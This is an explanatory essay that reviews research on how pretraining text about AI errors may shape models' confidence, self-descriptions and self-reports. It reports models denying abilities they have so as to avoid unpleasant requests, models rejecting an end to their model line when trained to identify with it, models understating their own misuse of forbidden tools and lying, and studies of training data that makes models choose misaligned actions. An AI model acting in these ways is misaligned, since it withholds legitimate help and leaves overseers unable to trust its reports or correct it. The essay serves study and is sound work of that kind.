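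Post-training used about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by training on preferences between answers. Afterwards, the model with good examples still made the fewest misaligned choices. Contrary to the hypothesis, the model with bad examples added throughout now chose the misaligned action less often than the model with no added documents (27% compared with 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added the bad examples only in midtraining, the increase in misaligned choices was larger and persisted after post-training.

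If errors worked the same way, a model that read many articles early in its training about chatbots inventing court cases might invent fewer cases itself, because it would have learned to represent the fault that post-training penalises. The same articles might do harm if they came near the end of pretraining.

The gap between 45% and 31% should be treated with some caution. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first action would score 50%. The model trained on the full collection leaned most strongly towards the first action, which would pull its score towards 50% whatever it had learned about AI. The researchers also trained each model only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

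Another of their results supports the idea that text about AI matters. After post-training, the prompt "You are an AI assistant" raised misaligned choices in the full-collection model from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model stayed at 31%. One would expect this if the label "AI" makes a model draw on what it has read about AI, since the filtered model had read much less.

All these figures describe conduct in dramatic situations. Tice and colleagues didn't test whether the models believed themselves reliable, or how confident they were in their answers. None of the nine categories in their blocklist is for errors or hallucination, though terms such as "OpenAI" and "LLM" would have caught much of the text about them. The paper doesn't count that text, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of stories about killer robots.

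The filtered model offers a weak test of imitation. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, it answered 10% of the questions correctly after post-training, compared with 11% for the full-collection model. Both scored 53% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. If training on text about chatbots made models much more error-prone, the filtered model should have scored higher. But when models get so few answers right, their accuracy has little room to fall, and the scores don't separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance.

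The effects of this sort of text also seem to be narrow. Stories about benevolent AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, improved the models' choices much less than documents that resembled the test scenarios did. The models hardly differed on a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. It would therefore be risky to assume that text about one kind of AI failure affects every other kind of conduct.

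### Where the stock phrases come from

A model that ends its legal answers with "AI can make mistakes" may have learned to do so directly from its developer rather than in pretraining. The developer could have put the sentence into example dialogues or rewarded answers that included it. Šekrst traced a similar phrase, "as an AI language model", through the training data of two families of open models.

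The phrase doesn't occur in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. In Dolma, a later collection, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example dialogues that turned the later model into an assistant, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion. By these figures, Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens contain about 730 copies of the phrase. The dialogues are about 4,000 times smaller but contain more than twice as many copies.

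Šekrst had predicted that models would learn this way of talking from recent web text, but the prediction failed. At the end of pretraining, when the later model was given "As an AI language model, I don't have", it assigned a probability of 0.001 to "feelings" as the next word and 0.96 to "access". After the model was trained on the example dialogues, the probability of "feelings" was about 0.25.

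The same stage taught the model to describe itself as an AI. It did so in the first person in 1.8% of its continuations at the end of pretraining and in 31.1% after the example dialogues. During pretraining it had mostly written about AI in the third person, which it did in 29% of its continuations. Of the rare first-person cases in that period, 74% came when the prompt was a story about a chatbot. The first-person descriptions also depended on the chat format. When Šekrst gave the finished assistant the same prompts as plain text, without the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, they fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

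The doubt that followed the treaty answer may have a similar origin. If so, reports of *Mata v. Avianca* didn't contribute to it, and training on more articles about chatbots' errors wouldn't change it. A warning taught this way would probably appear after answers to easy and hard legal questions alike, and might disappear outside the chat format.

This is an analogy, since Šekrst studied statements about consciousness in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and large commercial assistants go through far more post-training. Counting a phrase also shows only where the wording comes from. A model could learn that AI makes mistakes from thousands of documents that contain no first-person statements by an AI, and then learn in post-training to say so in the first person.

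### The assistant as a character

Before post-training, Tice and colleagues gave their models prompts that began "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)". Šekrst's model, at the same stage but without such a cue, rarely wrote as an AI. So a model may first learn what AIs are like from people's descriptions, and begin to act on them only when something indicates that it is an AI.

Marks and colleagues give a general account of this, the persona selection model, on Anthropic's research blog. During pretraining, a model learns to write as many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. A character who slips security flaws into code is probably not conscientious, so training a model on such code can make it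 behave badly in unrelated conversations. A sentence describing the Assistant is also evidence about it, which is how they explain the German-speaking Pangolin.

One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on the AIs it has read about. When Marks and colleagues started a reply by Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock goal of runaway AIs in writing about AI, and they think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this answer. They also cite findings that models' internal features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when a model is talking to a user.

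The account helps separate imitation from ignorance. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Marks and colleagues think a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" is like the ignorant author. A model that imitated earlier chatbots would be like the author who knows the temperature, because it would have the right answer available but write as an assistant who gets it wrong. Researchers could check by asking a model to give the same fact while writing in different roles. If it gave the right time limit as an aviation lawyer and the wrong one as a chatbot, ignorance of the treaty couldn't fully explain the error.

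Some evidence suggests that a tendency to make errors can be a character trait in this sense. The persona article cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as being evil, flattering people and hallucinating. Strengthening a pattern produced more of the behaviour, and training data could strengthen or weaken it. Training on articles about hallucinating chatbots might also affect the pattern for hallucinating, but that is a further inference.

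The blogger nostalgebraist gave a related account in the essay *the void* (2025). When developers first asked a pretrained model to write the replies of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained little about what one was like and the model had to guess most of the character. After ChatGPT became famous, later models could draw on what people had written about it. If so, a later model might use reports about any early chatbot as a description of the character it has to play. This would also help to explain why Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5.

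Both accounts make it plausible that earlier assistants shape later ones, but neither predicts how strongly. The example dialogues used in post-training are also evidence about the character. They come later and in concentrated form, so many examples of a careful assistant could outweigh the old reports. Marks and colleagues cite *Alignment Pretraining* as evidence that more text about malign AI produces a more malign assistant. In that paper, bad examples added late had this effect, but adding them throughout led to a less malign assistant after post-training. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains.

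### From a general belief to a particular case

Text about AI can lower a model's confidence in an answer only if a general belief about AI affects how the model judges a single case. The nearest evidence is an experiment about users. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on four sets of documents about why people use chatbots. Each set had 12,358 documents, and the sets matched in tasks, settings and genres. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. The other two described users who were pursuing their own legitimate goals or just getting a task done.

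Copies trained on documents describing users as exploitative attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. They were applying a general claim about users to particular people. They also revised their suspicions less when they saw the person's earlier requests. The models' beliefs shifted even when the documents made up only 1% of the training text. Their estimates of users' motives still differed after the researchers told them that their training had included false information.

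By analogy, reports that "AI invents cases" could make a model less confident in a correct answer about a treaty, and telling it that the reports were out of date might not restore its confidence. But the documents in this experiment were about users and did not cover how often models are right. Kumar and colleagues also trained on text about misaligned AI, which produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour, suggesting that the effects depend on what the text is about.

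Their results also show why researchers should measure confidence separately from caution. In one game, a model could send money to a chatbot user who had a record of returning it generously. Copies trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 on average, while copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, although both groups expected to get back about $15 if they sent the full $10. Similarly, an assistant that adds more warnings may be just as confident in its answers.

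A report about a predecessor may also have more effect on a model that counts the predecessor as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. For some versions, "I" meant the model's weights, and for others it meant the whole family of models, including successors. Although the dialogues expressed no preferences, the versions trained to identify with the family rejected a proposal to end the model line 27 percentage points more often than the original models did. They also objected less to changes in anything else, including their weights.

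The experiment didn't involve reports of errors, but researchers could extend it to include them. They could show the same report of a predecessor's invented cases to a version that identifies with its weights and to one that identifies with its family, then ask both about the treaty. If the family version lost more confidence, the self-description a developer chooses in post-training would partly determine which old reports its model applies to itself.

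### An experiment on text about hallucination

None of these experiments varied the amount of text about hallucination itself. Researchers could do so by adapting the design that Tice and colleagues used. They would first remove passages about chatbots' factual errors from a pretraining collection and replace them with other text. One model would learn from this collection alone. Each of the others would also get a set of invented documents, making up about 1% of its training text:

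- documents stating that AI systems often invent facts
- documents stating that AI systems rarely invent facts
- reports that one named chatbot, withdrawn in 2023, often invented facts
- documents stating that human experts often get facts wrong

The documents about human experts serve as a control, because any talk of mistakes might make a model more cautious. Comparing models trained on the reports about the withdrawn chatbot with models trained on the undated claims about AI would show whether models apply a report only to the system it describes. None of the documents should repeat the invented facts. An article about *Mata* that names the invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* could teach a model that the case exists, and the resulting error would look like imitation.

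Each model would then go through post-training twice, once with stock warnings about the assistant's own errors in the example dialogues and once without them. If the models warned users only when the dialogues had contained warnings, regardless of pretraining text, the dialogues would be the better explanation. If the documents about AI errors also produced warnings in models whose dialogues contained none, pretraining would have to be part of the explanation.

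To test for imitation, the researchers would count wrong answers and refusals separately. They would also ask each model how often it gets legal questions wrong, though its estimate may be inaccurate. To measure confidence, they would use only questions that all the models answered identically, and ask each model how likely its answer was to be right. If every model answered "two years" but some gave that answer a lower probability, the answers would show no difference in knowledge of the treaty that could explain the lower probability. The researchers should also ask how likely a human lawyer's answer is to be right, because a model that had become less confident in everyone's answers would lower both figures.

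A fall in confidence wouldn't always be harmful. If a model is right 80% of the time but claims to be 95% sure, training on text that lowers its stated confidence to 80% improves its calibration, the match between how sure it claims to be and how often it is right. But the improvement would be luck, because the documents weren't based on that model's accuracy. The same documents would make a model underconfident if it was right 95% of the time. Adding flattering documents about AI could instead raise a model's confidence without adding to its knowledge.

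Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from start to finish at about $35,000, so training on the five pretraining collections would cost about $175,000, plus the second round of post-training. Adding the documents only in midtraining would be much cheaper, since all the models could share one pretraining run. A smaller first step would be to measure how confident the models Tice and colleagues have already released are in their answers. If the filtered model were more confident than the full-collection model in answers they both got right, that would be a reason to run the full experiment, though it wouldn't show which of the removed documents made the difference.

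## Whether a model's account of its reliability is about that model

A model asked how often it gets legal questions wrong will usually give a figure. That figure is useful only if it depends on how that model performs. If nearly every model would give the same figure, it reflects what people have written about AI.

### Accurate but not specific

A self-report is a model's statement about its own behaviour, abilities or reliability. It is specific to the model if it predicts that model's behaviour better than a description of AI in general does.

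A model's report about its own reliability can be accurate without being specific to that model. Suppose a model says it is more reliable on the Montreal Convention than on a 1920s fishing treaty between two small countries. That is almost certainly true, but it is also true of every other chatbot, because people have written far more about the Montreal Convention. The model could have produced this claim without any information about itself.

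To test whether a model's account of its reliability is specific to that model, researchers need to compare it with the same model's account of AI assistants in general, or with other models' accounts of themselves. If those accounts predict the model's reliability as well as its self-report does, the self-report has added no information specific to that model.

### Asking about "you" and asking about AI

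Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran this test in *Strangers to Themselves* on twelve model entries, using nine evaluations that ranged from exam knowledge to blackmail and lying under pressure. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off.

In the evaluation of sycophancy, for example, a model answered exam questions in many subjects, and after each correct answer a user insisted that a different option was right. The researchers recorded how often the model gave in for each subject. They also asked it to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of +1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, while 0 would mean that they didn't help identify the subjects in which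 the model gave in more often.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the same questions | +0.28 |
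| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | +0.53 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be due to chance, but its 95% interval allows an advantage of at most about 0.03 for the question about "you".

The +0.35 overstates the problem, because averaging several models' answers cancels some of their random errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02. The answers about AI in general showed a similarly small advantage for the answering model's own behaviour, though they weren't about any individual model.

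Larger models' self-reports weren't detectably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the three leading models' self-reports were 0.02 better than those of the smaller models, with an interval from -0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

One result points slightly the other way. When models could see the questions, their self-predictions contained a little information that other models' behaviour did not, with a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar warn that this isn't enough to show self-knowledge, since a model might have picked up more from the questions than the other models' behaviour would suggest.

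### Why the exam is weak evidence

In the evaluation closest to the treaty question, models predicted their own accuracy in each subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their predictions correlated at +0.43 with their own accuracy and at +0.40 with other models'. Models largely find the same subjects hard, so there was little for a model to know about its own mistakes that didn't also apply to other models. The similar correlations therefore don't prove that models lack knowledge specific to themselves.

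Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a behaviour is peculiar to a model with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. For the exam the share is about 0.04, which means that r reached about 98% of c. A model with perfect insight into its own oddities would have had 4% of the variation in which to show it.

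The evaluation of demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole is more informative. Its model-specific share was 0.76, and the models saw everything that defined each case, yet they scored +0.26 whether asked about themselves or about AI in general. In a simulated airline's customer service, where models differ most in how often they break company policy, the question about "you" scored higher than the one about AI in general, at +0.11 compared with -0.09. But each of those correlations came from only seven conditions, and the models had seen only the opening of a long exchange.

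So the experiments are fairly good evidence that self-reports about conduct are generic, but they don't settle whether self-reports about errors of knowledge are too. A better test would use subjects in which models' error rates differ a lot, perhaps because one developer bought a legal database and another didn't.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the answers are so generic because models share a picture of AI assistants learned from text about them. They offer this as an interpretation and didn't test it by varying pretraining data. Another possible cause is that developers use similar example dialogues in post-training, which is where Šekrst found most copies of one stock phrase. Or each model's answers may just reflect how hard or tempting a question looks, which would make them similar without any beliefs about AI.

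### Models that expect to succeed

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested overestimated its success rate on short programming tasks. They gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 tasks, asked for the probability of success before each attempt, and separately had the models do the tasks. If reports of chatbots' errors had made models doubt themselves too much, one would expect the models to underestimate their success rates instead.

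Most of the models could still predict better than chance which tasks they would solve. Among Claude models, the overestimate shrank as general ability rose, but the other two families showed no such trend.

Starting a task didn't reliably improve models' estimates either. On 499 longer software-repair tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate of their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than models that didn't.

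The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the overestimate may well have changed since. The experiments also tested programming, and the results may not apply to law. The models might have been even more confident without text about AI errors, so their overconfidence doesn't show that such text has no effect. But it is evidence against the simple version of the worry, that a model that reads about *Mata v. Avianca* will expect to fail.

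Blandfort and Pawar also found that, on the six evaluations in which a high rate means bad behaviour, models gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. The gap fell to 9 points when the models saw the exact questions. On an evaluation of whether models misuse forbidden tools under pressure, every model answered that it never would, which understated the measured rates by 42 points on average. These answers show no sign that the models had absorbed reports of earlier systems' misconduct as facts about themselves.

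### Abilities that models deny

Models sometimes claim to be less able than they are. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* documents Claude 3 Sonnet denying that it could draw pictures out of text characters, although it could. When asked whether it was "physically" able to draw a cat this way, the model said yes and drew one, but when asked the same about a bomb, it said it did "not actually have the capability" and could only analyse existing images.

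A general belief about what chatbots can do can't explain why the model said it could draw a mango but not tear gas, even though the denial sounds like a stock description from another chatbot's documentation. In roughly three quarters of the pairs Anthropic tried, the model admitted the ability for the pleasant subject and denied it for the unpleasant one, and it never did the reverse. Reluctance to draw the unpleasant subject seems a more likely trigger than anything the model had read about earlier chatbots, though it could have borrowed the wording from such text. The post makes no strong claim about the cause or about how often this happens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't show the same pattern for these drawings.

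Another case in the post is closer to an outdated belief. Its author had spent hours watching copies of an early version of the next Claude 3.5 Sonnet use a computer, including to browse Wikipedia. When asked to find photos of the author on the web, a fresh copy replied that it couldn't access the internet, which had been true of many earlier chatbots. The reply may also have been a polite way to avoid an awkward request, which is how the author interprets it.

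A model's claims about its ability can be unstable even when the request isn't unpleasant. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write science, engineering and medical tasks that the models were confident they could do. The researchers then replaced some technical terms, translated the instructions into another major European language and changed the numbers by about 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 46% of the altered tasks infeasible, and GPT-4o labelled 79% infeasible.

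Kale and Nadadur infer that the models had been overconfident about the original tasks because they had memorised similar problems, but the data allow another reading. If the altered tasks were no harder, then in at least some of their refusals the models were denying abilities they had. The automatic rewriting may also have broken some tasks, since the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand.

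### Modest in general, confident in particular

A model can keep warning people that AI makes mistakes and still be too sure of its own answers. Suppose it is 95% sure of each of 100 legal answers. It should expect about five to be wrong, so it can consistently attach "AI can make mistakes" to all 100. If only 80 are right, the warning was true, but the model was overconfident by 15 percentage points. The warning includes no error rate, so it does nothing to correct the 95%.

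The warning may also be just a habit from post-training, while the model's confidence in "two years" depends on what it has learned about the treaty.

The exam results show something like this split within the same models. Given only a description of each subject, the models predicted accuracy 8 points below what they achieved. Their prediction for AI in general was 15 points below their own actual accuracy. Once they saw the questions, their predictions for themselves were 7 points too high. The models therefore show a trace of the pessimism about AI that one might expect from a reader of old error reports, but it disappears once they see the questions. The evidence for this is weak, because Blandfort and Pawar calculated these figures after seeing their main results, and a low guess about an unseen exam might be ordinary caution.

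### What a model might know from the inside

All this concerns what models say when asked about their behaviour across many cases. There is better evidence that a model has some information about the answer it is giving.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential study of two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has proposed is correct, and P(IK) is the probability it gives, before proposing one, that it knows the answer to a question. Larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and the results for P(True) on other tasks were encouraging. Models also learned to predict P(IK), but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

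A model can be well calibrated without using information specific to itself. If a question is hard for everyone, the model can predict its own failure from the question's difficulty alone.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own responses with another model's predictions of them. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer questions about its own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of a response would be. They also trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same kind of facts about Llama. Llama's predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o's by 17 percentage points. If the training examples had contained everything there was to know about Llama, GPT-4o should have done at least as well.

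In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with more training that included no facts about the new behaviour. The model's predictions about itself moved towards what it now did, a change that no report about a predecessor could reflect.

But the ability was narrow. Before the special training, which used 30,000 examples, models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. GPT-4o got 32.6% of such questions right before training and 49.4% after. Training didn't help with predictions about longer outputs such as stories, or carry over to related tasks.

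Later researchers often failed to find the same advantage in predicting whether an answer would be correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would get an exam question right, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama answers about 78% of the exam correctly, and a predictor that always said "right" would have done about as well.

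In a comparison that is harder to dismiss, Xiao and colleagues also let the predictors read the answers, and Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the material. Knowledge of the treaty helps more in judging whether "two years" is right than having produced that answer.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, may have found why the advantage is so hard to see. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity as it read a question, whether it would answer correctly. They trained others to make the same prediction from a different model's activity. Across whole tests, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the three models they used were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so a signal that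 Gemma will fail is also a decent signal that Llama will.

So they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, the model's own activity now gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. For mathematics, it still gave no advantage. The factual advantage grew in the later layers of the network, which would make sense if it came from the model trying to retrieve a particular fact. This is the best evidence that a model contains information about its own factual errors that another model lacks. But the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. And although a researcher's classifier could detect the information, that doesn't mean the models could report it.

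Two further results suggest that models can sometimes use such information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps to predict what it will do in other cases. The model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, even when the unrelated model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from access to the written reasoning behind the answer, but models that don't produce such reasoning also showed the advantage.

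*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, avoids self-reports. Models played a game in which they could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the team scored for every correct answer. Most models tended to keep the questions they had got right in an earlier test. The link was modest, with the best model scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. Cues such as question length may explain part of the link.

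That game also complicates the finding that models are overconfident. GPT-4.1 kept too many questions, but Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many that they could have answered. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to vary with the model and the kind of decision, which is another reason not to expect old error reports to push all models in the same direction.

### A shaky answer and an error rate

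These results fit together better if we distinguish between what a model might know about a single answer, such as that it is likely to be wrong, and what it might know about how often it is wrong on a topic such as treaties. Nearly all the evidence that models have internal information about their own reliability concerns single answers, while the generic self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves* concern error rates.

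Blandfort and Pawar give a plausible reason for the difference. A model produces text in repeated passes of computation through its weights. The second character of a response, or the difficulty of retrieving a date, can leave traces in a single pass, so training can teach the model to report it. An error rate across thousands of conversations isn't present in any one pass. They proposed this to explain why their own attempts to train self-knowledge into models had limited success, and nobody has tested it directly.

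They also found a sign that models' predictions contain information about single questions. When they showed models exam questions and asked each to predict how another named model would do, the predictions fitted the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question seems to start some of the processing needed to answer it, and this seems to influence the prediction whichever model it is about. The finding comes from their development data, and a related advantage in that data shrank to almost nothing in the final test, so it is only tentative.

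Knowing whether "two years" is likely to be wrong would help the airline passenger more than knowing an overall error rate. Suppose again that a model is 95% sure of each of 100 legal answers and gets 80 right. It gets 49 of the 50 easy questions right and 31 of the 50 hard ones. Lowering its confidence to 80% on every answer would make it calibrated overall, but answers that are 98% likely to be right would get the same figure as answers that are 62% likely to be right. At best, a report of a predecessor's errors could prompt a blanket reduction like this one.

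Knowing which of its answers are less reliable doesn't give a model its error rate either. If it averaged its confidence across a thousand legal answers and got 95%, it would estimate its error rate at 5%, but the true rate could be 20%. This could happen even if it ranked its answers perfectly from most to least reliable. Someone has to check the answers to find the true rate.

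## How measurements of one version could reach that version

If somebody checks a thousand of a model's legal answers and counts the wrong ones, the model's pretraining data can't include the result, because the tests happen after pretraining ends. But a developer could write the figure into the model's instructions, give the model a record of its own results, or train it further on the result.

For the figure to be good evidence about the answer the model gave the airline passenger, five things have to be true:

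1. It concerns this version of the model.
2. It comes from tests in this set-up, with the same tools, search access and instructions.
3. The test questions were of the same type as the passenger's.
4. The model has reason to trust whoever supplied the figure.
5. The figure is still true once the model has it.

The first three conditions keep the comparison class narrow. A figure that just misses one of them may still deserve some weight, as a predecessor's record does. The fourth matters because a model usually can't rerun the tests, and a user could type "you get 60% of treaty questions wrong" as a joke or to talk the model out of a correct answer.

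The fifth is less familiar. A driver who believes a report that she brakes too late may start braking earlier, which would make the report out of date. A patient's temperature, by contrast, doesn't change when a nurse reads it out.

### Instructions and system cards

The system prompt is the easiest place to put a measured error rate. A developer can finish training the model, test it, and then add the result to the prompt without changing the weights. The developer can also include the version, its tools and the kind of question the testers used.

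Willison reported in August 2024 that Anthropic had started publishing the system prompts of its chat apps. Other labs keep theirs private, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Lawfare describes the instructions in such prompts as dry and fairly straightforward. The passages that Willison and Lawfare quote are mostly about style. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 should leave out bullet points if a person asks it to, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shouldn't begin an answer with "Certainly". None of the quoted passages includes an error rate for the model.

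One instruction in the 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to describe an ability. It told the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind" and never to identify anyone from a photograph. The model in the app behaves this way because it follows the instruction, so the behavior doesn't show what the weights can do. Willison wondered whether the same models might be better with faces through the API, where these prompts don't apply. A model that read the instruction as a test result would be wrong about its own abilities.

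Willison also quotes the Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell on how to write a system prompt. She recommends collecting messages on which the model behaves badly, finding a prompt that fixes the behavior, looking for messages where the new prompt misfires, and repeating. So the people who write a prompt may well have a list of measured failures. But they write the prompt to fix those failures, and a failure count from before the change was measured on the same weights without the new prompt.

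A model with a search tool could instead look up its own system card. But it would need to know which card to look for, and models often get their own names wrong. Even the right card may report tests that were run without the search tool the passenger's chatbot has, or tests on questions unrelated to treaties.

Web pages are also easy to fake. In a training document for Claude Opus 4.5, parts of which Willison quotes, Anthropic tells Claude to be wary of malicious content that tries to hijack its actions. A page claiming that Claude gets most treaty questions wrong could be such an attempt. The developer's own prompt is a better source because fewer people can write to it. But a model's acceptance of a line in its prompt is little evidence that the line is true, since one false line was enough to make GPT-4o associate "me" with Gemini.

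### What Anthropic tells Claude about earlier AIs

Anthropic also writes about Claude's relation to other AI systems in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on the character and values the company intends Claude to have. By Willison's count, it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published prompt for Opus 4.5. Anthropic uses it to train future versions of Claude.

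Anthropic writes that Claude is a new kind of entity, different from every earlier idea of AI that appears in its training data, including science-fiction robots and simple chat assistants. It adds that this data probably doesn't reflect "the kind of entity each new Claude model is", and that fears about AI don't necessarily apply to Claude. It also says Claude doesn't have to see its values and character as similar to those of other companies' models.

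The phrase "each new Claude model" suggests that descriptions of an older Claude may not fit a newer one. The passage doesn't state this directly, and it mentions earlier Claude models only to note that Claude knows they exist. Still, a model that had learned that older descriptions may not fit it would have reason to question whether an older model's error rate applies to it.

The new model would not have a figure to replace the old one. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude, like any agent, can make mistakes, "including, sometimes, high-stakes mistakes", which is as general as "AI makes mistakes". The constitution covers all of Anthropic's main public models, so any error rate it gave would have to be true of several versions at once.

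If the passage loosens a model's link to its predecessors and nothing replaces that link, the model could dismiss every report of an old fault, including faults it has inherited. Anthropic guards against this to some extent by telling Claude that parts of its conduct and thinking will probably fall short of the constitution, and by asking it to try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked. Claude can't make those predictions from the constitution alone. But Anthropic also promises to tell Claude "the things it needs to know about its situation", and a measured error rate could reasonably count as one of those.

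thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the document and the discussion of it will spread through the training data of later models, including other companies' models. A model from another company could then read that Claude needn't see itself as similar to earlier AIs. For that reader, this would be one more text about a different system.

### Nine jobs in a row

Chatbots rarely find out whether an answer was right. The passenger sues in time or doesn't, and nobody tells the model.

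Barkan and colleagues tested what happens when models do get this feedback. They offered each model nine programming jobs, one after another. The model could turn a job down or accept it, earning $1 if its code worked and losing $1 if it didn't. It estimated its chance of success each time. All the earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth job the model could read its record from the first eight. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, and they ran 512 sequences of nine jobs.

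This record meets the first three conditions about as well as any could, because it comes from the same weights, in the same conversation, on the same sort of task. But the model has to rely on the researchers' report of the results.

Some models made good use of it. By the fifth job, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, the share a model with perfect foresight would accept, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profits stayed near zero. Most of the improvement came from taking fewer jobs, since the models became only slightly better, if at all, at telling which jobs they could do.

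On the ninth job, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, although each could do only about half of the jobs. This may be reasonable, because eight results are not many. A model that started with the confidence justified by eight successes in ten earlier jobs, and then saw four successes and four failures, should estimate its chance at 12 in 18, or 67%. But it would need a good reason for that initial confidence, and the same models had also overestimated their success on ordinary programming tasks.

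Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell a lot while its estimates fell only a little, so it became more cautious without becoming much less confident. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, after allowing for their dislike of risk, so the weakness was in the probabilities.

A record like this is a flawed guide to later work for two reasons. The model learns how a job turned out only if it accepted the job, so a model that turned down the jobs it would have failed would build up a record that overstates its ability. The 50% success rate also results from how the researchers picked the jobs. A model that applied this rate to ordinary programming work would be relying on results that came from the right version but from a different mix of jobs.

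### Reading one's own results

Blandfort and Pawar instead showed each model a written record of its measured rates in some parts of an evaluation and asked it to predict the rest. In the exam, for example, a model might see its accuracy in chemistry and history and then predict its accuracy in law. On average, the predictions correlated at +0.19 with the model's behaviour, up from +0.04 when the model had only a description of the situation.

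The researchers then gave the same records to Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst and told it which model each record belonged to. Its predictions correlated at +0.28 with that model's behaviour. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.19, so the analyst was probably better, but perhaps only slightly.

Much of the gap comes from the evaluation of lying under pressure, where the analyst scored +0.66 and the models +0.21. A model may be reluctant to predict its own lies even when given the figures, and the analyst may also have been a better forecaster than some of the smaller models. It is harder to explain why models predicted their own behaviour no better after reading their own records than after reading another model's. They showed no sign of combining what they read with private knowledge of themselves.

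These scores measure only whether a model's estimates were higher for the subjects where its error rates were higher. If a model is given a record showing that it got 20% of chemistry questions and 25% of history questions wrong, it might raise its estimate for law from 5% to 20%, which could be a big improvement. But if it raised its estimates for all the other subjects by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change. So a record could still help correct a model's estimate of its overall error rate, even though these scores are low.

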